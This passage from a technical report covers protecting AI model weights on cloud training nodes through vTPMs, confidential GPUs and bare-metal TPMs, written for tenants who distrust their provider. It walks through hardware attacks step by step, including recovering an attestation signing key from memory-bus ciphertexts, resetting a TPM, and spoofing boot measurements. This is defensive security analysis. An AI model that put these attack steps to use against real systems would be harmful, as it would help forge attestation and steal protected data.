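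Narayanan and colleagues considered an attacker with root access to the guest who starts a second software TPM and requests a new hardware report for its key. That report has a genuine AMD signature and the correct launch measurement, but it shows that the request came from a lower privilege level, so the verifier has to require level 0. A dishonest provider might instead launch the guest without the SVSM, which would put the whole operating system at level 0. The report would then show the right privilege level but the wrong launch measurement, so the verifier has to check both.

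The vTPM's keys are secure only if the random numbers used to generate them are unpredictable. The prototype gets these numbers from a processor instruction that the host can't influence, but the researchers point out that a bug once made this instruction return a constant on some AMD hardware. An attacker who could predict the numbers could recreate the keys and sign any quote, so the researchers suggest mixing in a second source of randomness.

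The design was faster than the usual arrangement, in which the vTPM runs on the host beside QEMU, a common program for running virtual machines. In tests that ran each command 3,000 times, the researchers' vTPM took about a fifth as long to read PCRs or produce a quote, and a little over half as long to extend a PCR. A physical TPM chip took 262 milliseconds to produce a quote, roughly 25,000 times as long. These figures cover only TPM commands, not any slowdown from encrypting the guest's memory.

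A disk key sealed in an ephemeral vTPM would be lost at the next restart. The researchers therefore seal the disk key under an intermediate key that the tenant keeps elsewhere. After each boot, the tenant attests the guest and encrypts the intermediate key to the new vTPM. Training nodes that get their storage keys from a verifier at every boot don't need this step, so an ephemeral vTPM suits them well.

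COCONUT-SVSM is an open-source project that develops the same idea for general use. KVM Forum's *Coconut-SVSM* (2024) describes the project's vTPM as ephemeral and sets out a plan to add encrypted storage, which the guest would unlock by attesting early in the boot. FOSDEM's *Updates on Coconut SVSM* (2025) reported that Linux could run under the module on SEV-SNP, that none of the module's services could yet keep state between boots, and that work on Intel TDX was under way.

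Protected memory doesn't fix flaws in the vTPM's code. The prototype and COCONUT-SVSM both build on the TPM reference implementation, so they may have the key-confusion flaw disclosed in August 2026 unless their developers have corrected it.

### Confidential GPUs

A model's weights spend most of a training run in GPU memory, so encrypting CPU memory protects only part of the training job. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends protection to the GPU. The GPU and its driver set up an encrypted connection, and the GPU signs evidence about its firmware and settings with a key that NVIDIA has certified.

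Google documents two machine types with this mode in Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*:

| | A3 High | G4 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine type | `a3-highgpu-1g` | `g4-standard-48` |
| GPU | One NVIDIA H100 | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 |
| Processor protection | Intel TDX | AMD SEV |
| Ways to rent it | Spot or flex-start | On demand, spot, flex-start or reserved |

G4 has a newer GPU than A3 High but weaker protection. It uses plain SEV, which doesn't detect memory tampering, and Google's signed firmware endorsements cover only SEV-SNP and TDX. A3 High is therefore the better choice for a tenant worried about the hypervisor, although it is harder to obtain. Google can reclaim a spot instance at any time, and a flex-start instance runs for at most seven days, so the job has to save checkpoints and resume on another machine.

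To turn the mode on, the tenant installs NVIDIA's driver, enables the Linux kernel's cryptographic functions for it, sets the driver to keep its connection to the GPU open, and restarts the VM. Because this setup happens inside the guest, the mode may be off even if the machine type supports it, so a verifier should check the GPU's evidence before releasing the key to the weights.

The GPU's evidence doesn't establish which computer the GPU is in. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) forged the processor's report, which let them pass NVIDIA's attestation with evidence from a GPU in a different machine while their own workload ran without any protection. In a genuine confidential VM, a measured program can request the evidence over its own encrypted connection and reject evidence from any other GPU. The verifier should therefore check the processor's report first, then accept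 GPU evidence only from a program covered by that report and the boot measurements.

The main obstacle for large training runs is the size of these machines. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out clustering confidential GPU instances for multi-node workloads, and it lists no machines with several GPUs or with Google's own AI chips. A job on 128 nodes with eight GPUs each therefore can't run on Google Cloud's confidential instances.

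Standard mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer needs roughly 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. One H100 with 80 GB has room for about 5 billion parameters, not counting the intermediate results of each step. Methods that train only a small set of added weights can handle larger models, so fine-tuning is a more realistic use of one GPU than training a large model from scratch.

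Extending the protection to a cluster is difficult because training nodes exchange gradients by RDMA, and a network card normally can't access a confidential VM's private pages. Each transfer therefore has to be encrypted and copied through an unprotected buffer. Newer AMD processors have a feature, Trusted I/O, that removes this step. The guest first verifies the device's identity and firmware, and the processor then lets the device use private memory directly. The processor, the device and the guest all have to support Trusted I/O.

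The slowdown on a single GPU depends on how much data the job moves between the processor and the GPU, because each transfer must be encrypted. Little data crosses that connection if the model and its data stay in GPU memory. Google also warns of lower network bandwidth, higher latency and longer boot times on confidential VMs, but gives no figures. A tenant should time a few hundred training steps with the mode on and off before choosing these machines.

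Confidential VMs without GPUs are easier to use and suit the verifier, the key server and the image builder, which may run on shared hosts.

### What the provider still controls

The provider can still stop a guest at any time. No processor can prevent this, so a tenant that can't tolerate an interruption needs checkpoints and perhaps a second provider.

The hypervisor can also detect when the guest pauses, which memory pages it accesses and how it uses the processor's shared caches. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google used such signals to infer sensitive data from TDX guests, according to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026). Intel says programmers can prevent the attack by following its guidance to write code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. That is feasible for a cryptographic library but much harder for a whole training program.

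The provider also installs the processor's firmware updates. A hardware report is more useful than an ordinary quote for checking these updates because it contains the firmware version, so the verifier can reject an old one. But some flaws undermine the report itself. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack presented in 2026 in which a malicious host misdirects memory traffic while an AMD server boots. The host can then read and change a confidential VM's memory and forge its reports. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in every attempt and didn't require physical access to the server.

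*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their signing keys. Asad and colleagues explain that someone with this secret can forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring a recent version doesn't help. AMD has patched the first flaw in the attack, but it can't change the secret, which it fused into the chip at manufacture. Anyone who extracted the secret before the update can still forge that processor's reports. This matters on Google Cloud, which offers SEV-SNP only on Milan processors.

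### Attacks on the memory bus

AMD and Intel both assume that nobody physically tampers with a running server. In 2025, researchers showed that such tampering can be done cheaply with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, the first of two such attacks on AMD and Intel servers. It needs a device that costs less than 50 euros and makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. The attacker can then reach protected memory through an address that the processor doesn't guard. AMD's firmware checks for such aliases when a server boots, but according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a cheap interposer evaded that check.

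TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and works on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Their interposer only reads memory traffic, but that is enough because the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who knows what some of the data must be can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and recognize the values later.

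The researchers used this to steal the key that vouches for Intel's hardware reports. Each time the processor signs something with that key, it picks a secret random number k and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by k. To save time, the code first stores a table of multiples in memory and then looks up one entry for every few bits of k:

1. The attacker records the ciphertext of each table entry as the code writes it.
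2. The code reads an entry, and the attacker matches its ciphertext to the dictionary. If the code handles 4 bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and each match reveals 4 bits of k.
3. After 64 matches, the attacker knows all 256 bits.
4. The attacker calculates the private key d from the public signature values r and s, the hash z of the signed message, and the curve's fixed order n:

```
d = (s × k − z) / r   mod n
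```

The researchers needed only one signature to steal the key. It came from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date, and it let them sign a TDX report for any computer, including one with no protection. On AMD's newest servers, ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer reads it directly from the wires. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a confidential VM on those servers.

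Neither AMD nor Intel plans a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* both say that physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update couldn't change the encryption. AMD has occasionally gone beyond its stated scope. In December 2025 it released new firmware for a different physical attack, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, and a bit in the hardware report shows whether a server has that protection.

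A repair would need new processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's older technology for personal computers resisted these attacks by encrypting the same data differently on every write. Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow, and the paper describes a hardware fix in 2026 as unrealistic.

Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks confirm the designers' decision to leave physical access out of the threat model. This describes the design fairly, but it doesn't help a tenant that distrusts its provider, because the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building. TEE.fail requires both control of the host's kernel and access to the memory slots, which a provider acting under a court order already has, though a lone technician would find it hard to get both.

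The attacks also create a risk from outsiders, because someone who has extracted a key from their own Intel server can sign reports that appear genuine, pose as one of the tenant's nodes and request the storage key. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check where a machine is, or accept only processors on a list of known machines. A tenant can check the location by requiring the provider's signature as well as the processor's, since an outsider with an extracted Intel key does not have the provider's. On Azure, the vTPM's attestation key has a certificate from Microsoft's certificate authority, and on Google Cloud the verifier can get a named instance's key from Google's API.

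A list of approved processors is harder to apply on a rented cloud. The tenant doesn't choose which server its node runs on, and AMD offers providers an alternative signing key whose certificate doesn't identify the individual chip.

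## Bare-metal instances: physical TPMs and provider-supplied ones

A tenant who rents a bare-metal instance gets a whole server and runs their own kernel directly on the hardware, with no provider hypervisor. A confidential VM still runs on the provider's hypervisor, but the processor protects the VM from it. Google Cloud's *Bare metal instances* recommends bare-metal instances mainly to customers who want to run their own hypervisors, but Google also rents some of its largest training machines this way.

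Without a hypervisor, the provider knows less about what the server is doing. Google normally gets CPU-usage figures from the hypervisor, so a bare-metal tenant that wants them has to install Google's monitoring agent. Google also can't move a running bare-metal instance to another server, so it normally has to shut the instance down for maintenance.

### What changes without a hypervisor

A hypervisor can copy a storage key from a guest's memory, but a bare-metal instance has no hypervisor beneath the tenant's kernel. The kernel also controls the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a network card or other device can reach. An attacker on the provider's side therefore has to go through the firmware, a device or the physical server.

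The boot record can also start earlier than in a VM, whose PCRs start with its virtual firmware and usually contain nothing about the physical server. On a server that follows the Trusted Computing Group's specification, PCR 0 covers the server's firmware code, and PCRs 2 and 3 cover add-in cards. To check these PCRs, the tenant needs reference measurements for the firmware, which only the server's maker or the provider can supply. A cluster with several firmware versions will have several correct sets of PCR values.

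A physical TPM's endorsement key normally has a certificate from the TPM's maker. The provider doesn't have the TPM's private keys, so it can't sign false PCR values by editing a program on the host. The TPM may be a separate chip or firmware inside the processor. AMD's firmware TPM has the key-confusion flaw disclosed in August 2026. CERT/CC had no statement about the flaw from the chip makers Infineon and Nuvoton.

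The maker's certificate shows that a genuine TPM signed the quote, but not which server that TPM is in. An altered node can forward the verifier's request to a clean server, so the verifier has to know which endorsement key belongs to which node. On a rented server, the tenant usually learns this from the provider or reads the key from the node. Some server makers issue certificates that list the TPM fitted to each motherboard, which would let the tenant check the match independently if the provider passed them on.

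An attacker with physical access could also reset a separate TPM chip by controlling the motherboard wire that carries its reset signal. They could do this while the server runs altered software, then extend the approved digests into the cleared PCRs. The next quote would have a genuine signature but false PCR values. A TPM counts its resets and includes the count in each quote, so a verifier that already had a quote from the same boot could notice the extra reset.

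### What the provider still controls

Servers in data centres usually have a management controller, a small computer on the motherboard with its own processor, firmware and network connection. The provider uses it to switch the server on and off, change firmware settings and install new firmware. If someone uses the controller to replace the server's firmware, PCR 0 should change at the next boot. But the server's PCRs don't normally record what software the controller itself runs, so altering only that software will probably not change the quote.

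Part of the server's firmware keeps running after the operating system starts. On servers with Intel or AMD processors, this code can interrupt the kernel and normally has access to its memory. Arm servers have firmware with similar powers. Malicious firmware could therefore do much of what a malicious hypervisor can. But a TPM can record the firmware's hash, which gives the tenant an advantage over using an ordinary VM, where the vTPM doesn't record the hypervisor's hash.

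The provider also supplies the boot disk. According to Google Cloud, an A4X Max, its training machine with NVIDIA's GB300 chips, can boot only from Hyperdisk Balanced, a type of Google network storage. If that storage returned an altered kernel, correct firmware would measure it and the verifier would reject the node. The storage could also return the approved kernel at boot and an altered training program later. The boot measurements wouldn't show this, but dm-verity would reject the altered blocks if the program were on a read-only image it protected.

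The network is harder to protect. An A4X Max node exchanges training data at up to 3,200 gigabits per second over Google's network, and RDMA traffic is normally unencrypted. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, and the training method reassembles all the weights on every node during each step. If the weights all arrived through the network cards, the transfer would take at least:

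```
10^12 × 2 bytes        = 2,000 GB
3,200 gigabits/second  = 400 GB/second
2,000 / 400            = 5 seconds
```

Someone recording one node's traffic could therefore collect the whole model within one training step, without touching the server or changing a PCR. Some of the weights would travel over the faster links between GPUs in the same rack, but the provider supplies those too. The tenant would have to encrypt the traffic, which at these speeds needs support from the network cards.

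A tenant can also restore the provider's access by installing its software. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine release notes* (2026) describe the guest agent as part of the essential software on its instances, and announce a service that automatically installs and updates other agents across a tenant's VMs. A provider that can update a program with administrator rights on the node can read the weights without a hypervisor. A tenant worried about the provider should find out which agents its image contains, remove any it doesn't need and turn off automatic updates for the rest.

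A tenant who runs a hypervisor on the server is responsible for securing it. When Google Cloud patched its own hosts against Januscape, the VM escape disclosed in July 2026, it told customers running their own hypervisors to update their kernels. A training job that uses the whole server can avoid this work by running without a hypervisor.

### Oracle's shielded instances

Oracle's *Shielded Instances* lists eight bare-metal shapes (Oracle's term for machine types) that offer a hardware TPM and Secure Boot, either of which the tenant can turn on without the other. None of the eight is a GPU shape, so the feature doesn't help with training nodes, although a tenant could run its verifier or key server on one of them.

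On Linux, Oracle provides measured boot only on VMs. For bare metal, it suggests an open-source solution. The tenant therefore gets a TPM but must itself collect the quotes, find the reference measurements and run the verifier.

Oracle's measured boot for VMs resembles Google's integrity monitoring, except that Oracle shows the result as a coloured shield in its console and checks different registers:

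| | Oracle shielded VM | Google Shielded VM on Linux |
|---|---|---|
| PCRs that affect the result | 0 and 2 | 4 and 7 |
| An altered kernel | Doesn't change the shield's colour | Fails the late boot check |
| Altered virtual firmware | Should turn the shield red | Not directly checked |

Oracle chose PCRs 0 and 2 because they cover the VM's virtual firmware, which contains the certificates that Secure Boot relies on. If Secure Boot is off, a tenant watching only the shield would miss a malicious kernel. The tenant can copy the other PCR values from the console and compare them itself, but Oracle doesn't keep a list of known good values. Some measurements also vary with the VM's shape and size.

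Shielded instances don't support custom images. The tenant has to start from one of Oracle's standard images and install its own software afterwards, so it can't use one measured image that contains everything. These instances also don't support confidential computing.

Oracle has no copy of anything a tenant stores in a physical TPM. Nobody can duplicate or roll back those secrets by copying a file, as they could with a vTPM, but the secrets stay on the old server when the tenant moves the instance to another one. The tenant therefore needs another copy of any sealed disk key, or a verifier that can release it again, just as with a VM that loses its vTPM.

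### A Google vTPM without a hypervisor

AWS offers NitroTPM only on virtualized instance types. Most of Google Cloud's bare-metal machine types also had no vTPM features in May 2026, but Google named A4X Max and the general-purpose C4A as exceptions.

Google offers GB300 chips only on bare-metal A4X Max instances. It offers A4X, the version with the older GB200 chips, only as VMs.

Google's documentation calls the device on A4X Max a vTPM but doesn't explain what runs it. The hypervisor runs the vTPM on a Shielded VM, but A4X Max has no hypervisor, so its vTPM must run somewhere else. It could be a program on one of Google's network cards or on the management controller, or firmware in a protected mode of the main processor.

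Another candidate is Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* explains how a server with Titan starts:

1. Titan prevents the processor from reading its boot firmware until Titan has verified that firmware.
2. If the check succeeds, Titan releases the processor from reset and the firmware runs.
3. The firmware can measure the later boot images and send the measurements to Titan.

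This lets Google identify the firmware and operating system, starting with the first instruction the processor runs. Google would have to give a tenant a signed copy of the measurements for the tenant to use them. A link like the one Google Cloud planned between Titan and its VMs' vTPMs would give the first measurements on A4X Max a stronger basis, but Google's description of the machine doesn't mention one.

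The vTPM's location determines what an attacker who controls it could do. A vTPM on a network card might give the attacker false quotes but no direct view of the server's memory, provided the kernel has set up the IOMMU to block the card. The attacker could still combine false quotes with control of the boot disk:

1. The network storage gives the server an altered kernel.
2. The firmware measures the altered kernel and sends its digest to the vTPM.
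3. The vTPM discards that digest and records the approved one.
4. The verifier receives a quote with the expected values and releases the storage key.
5. The altered kernel copies the key and, later, the weights.

Secure Boot would block an unsigned kernel in step 2 if the firmware were genuine and Secure Boot were on, but the provider also supplies the firmware. On a server with a physical TPM, step 3 would require attacking the chip or its connection to the processor.

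It is also unclear who certifies the vTPM's keys and what its PCR 0 contains. A tenant who rents an A4X Max can check who certifies the keys by reading the endorsement key's certificate and requesting the instance's keys from Google's API. A certificate from a chip maker would suggest a physical TPM, while keys that only Google vouches for would leave the tenant relying on Google. The event log shows what went into PCR 0. If it has only the three entries that Google Cloud lists for its VMs, then PCR 0 on the A4X Max, like PCR 0 on those VMs, doesn't contain a hash of the firmware.

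Until Google documents the design, a tenant should treat a quote from A4X Max as a statement by Google, like one from a Shielded VM. Bare metal would still make it harder for Google to read the server's memory.

The same question applies to A5X, Google's next training machine. NVIDIA announced it in April 2026 as a bare-metal instance built on its Vera Rubin chips. A5X was missing from Google's list of bare-metal machines in May, but a later version includes it, with four GPUs per server, vTPM support and availability in one Oregon zone.

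It is less certain whether tenants can rent A5X without a special arrangement. Google Cloud recorded the release of several other machine types between late June and 22 October, but not A5X. However, Google Cloud's *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October* (2026) reported updates to A5X. A tenant should confirm its availability and vTPM support with Google before planning a cluster around it.

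### Servers that had earlier tenants

A new VM starts with virtual firmware supplied by the provider, and software running in the VM normally can't write to the physical server's firmware. A bare-metal tenant, however, has administrator rights on the physical machine and, depending on the provider's protections, may be able to change the firmware of the server, network cards, GPUs or management controller. If the provider doesn't detect and undo those changes, they will still be there when the next tenant uses the server.

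A large cluster has many chances to include such a server. With four GPUs per server, a job on 1,024 GPUs needs 256 of them. If one server in 10,000 had malicious firmware from an earlier tenant, the chance of getting at least one would be:

```
1 − 0.9999^256 ≈ 2.5%
```

The 1 in 10,000 is an invented figure. Replacement servers would add to the risk during a long run.

A check like Titan's would prevent the processor from starting with altered firmware, but it wouldn't necessarily cover the firmware of GPUs and network cards. A baseline that the tenant records on its first boot would include any changes an earlier tenant made. If the tenant can't get reference measurements from the server's maker or the provider, it can at least compare PCRs 0 to 3 across many servers of the same model to identify unusual ones.

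An earlier tenant can leave keys and stored values in the physical TPM, and clearing the TPM removes them. Clearing doesn't change the endorsement key, so the maker's certificate remains valid. Oracle says in its instructions that it deletes any Machine Owner Keys when the tenant terminates an instance, but it doesn't say there whether it also clears the physical TPM.

A physical TPM's endorsement key is permanent, so when a tenant returns a server, the next customer gets a machine with the same key. If the first tenant's verifier still accepts that key, the new customer passes the identity check and only needs to match the PCRs. On an ordinary VM, the provider creates a new vTPM for each instance, so the next customer doesn't get the old key.

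The August 2026 key-confusion flaw could make this worse. CERT/CC doesn't discuss rented servers, but a bare-metal tenant normally has the privileged access that the attack needs, so an earlier tenant could have obtained a certificate for their own attestation key. If the certificate came from an authority that serves all the provider's customers, that tenant could keep signing false quotes in the server's name after returning it.

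A tenant that receives a used server with a physical TPM can reduce these risks as follows:

1. Ask the provider to reinstall or verify all the server's firmware, including the management controller's, and to confirm that the TPM has the August fix.
2. Check the endorsement key's certificate and compare the key with the one the provider lists for that server.
3. Clear the TPM and restore the default Secure Boot keys and boot settings.
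4. Create a new attestation key and certify it through the tenant's own authority. Reject any certificate issued before the tenant received the server.
5. Compare the PCRs with the reference measurements, and only then release a storage key.
6. Before returning the server, clear the TPM again, erase the local disks and remove the endorsement key from the verifier's list.

On a cluster of 256 servers, the tenant would have to automate these steps. Steps 1 and 2 still depend on the provider, because the tenant usually can't inspect the management controller or see the TPM on the motherboard.

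### Testing a GPU cloud's servers

Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe are another source of training machines. Before committing to any of them, a tenant can rent a single server and test what it can attest:

- The device file `/dev/tpm0` shows whether Linux can use a TPM. If it is missing, the provider may have turned the TPM off in the firmware settings.
- The command `tpm2_getekcertificate` looks for the endorsement key's certificate. The name of the issuer helps show whether the TPM comes from a chip or processor maker, or from the provider.
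- The command `tpm2_eventlog` displays the boot log, which shows whether PCR 0 includes hashes of the firmware or only a version number.
- Booting with a harmless extra option on the kernel command line should change PCR 8, 9 or 12, depending on the boot loader. If none of them changes, the image doesn't measure its command line.

The tenant has to ask the provider who can log in to the management controller, what the provider does to the firmware between customers, and whether it will supply reference measurements and give notice before changing them. The tenant can rely more on a promise to reinstall firmware if it can compare the resulting measurements with values from the server's maker.

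The tenant should also ask whose software runs on the server. If the provider manages Kubernetes for the tenant, it may have administrator rights on every node. With those rights, the provider could read the weights through its own programs, even though the server is bare metal.

### An altered kernel, then altered firmware

Suppose two training nodes have Secure Boot off. One is a Google Shielded VM and the other is a bare-metal server with a physical TPM. An intruder replaces the kernel on each node, then restarts both nodes.

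On the VM, PCR 4 changes. Google's late boot check fails, and the tenant can see the new value in Google's logs or in a quote. Someone who controls the host could hide the change by sending the vTPM the old digest.

On the bare-metal server, PCR 4 or PCR 9 changes, depending on the boot loader. The tenant sees the change only if it runs its own verifier. The server has no hypervisor that could hide the change, so to hide it the attacker would need altered firmware, access to the TPM's wiring, or a clean server to answer in the node's place.

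The intruder then restores the kernel and alters the firmware. On the VM, this could be the guest's virtual firmware or the physical server's firmware. A change to the virtual firmware alters PCR 0 only if it comes with a new version number that the vTPM records, and Google's integrity check ignores PCR 0. A change to the physical server's firmware doesn't appear in the vTPM. Google may detect it through Titan, but the tenant has to rely on Google to fix it.

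On the bare-metal server, PCR 0 should change. Let F be the digest of the original firmware and F′ the digest of the altered version. If the code that takes the first measurement is intact, it extends F′. If the intruder has altered that code too, it can extend F instead:

```
first measuring code intact:   PCR0 = H(0 || F′)   the verifier rejects the node
first measuring code altered:  PCR0 = H(0 || F)    the verifier accepts the node
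```

Real firmware extends several digests into PCR 0, but the same trick works for each of them. The best defence is for a component that the intruder can't rewrite to check or measure the first block of firmware before it runs. Some processors can do this themselves, and Titan does it from outside the processor. A tenant who rents bare metal for the attestation it offers should ask what performs that first check, whether the tenant can see the result, and who holds the key that approves new firmware.
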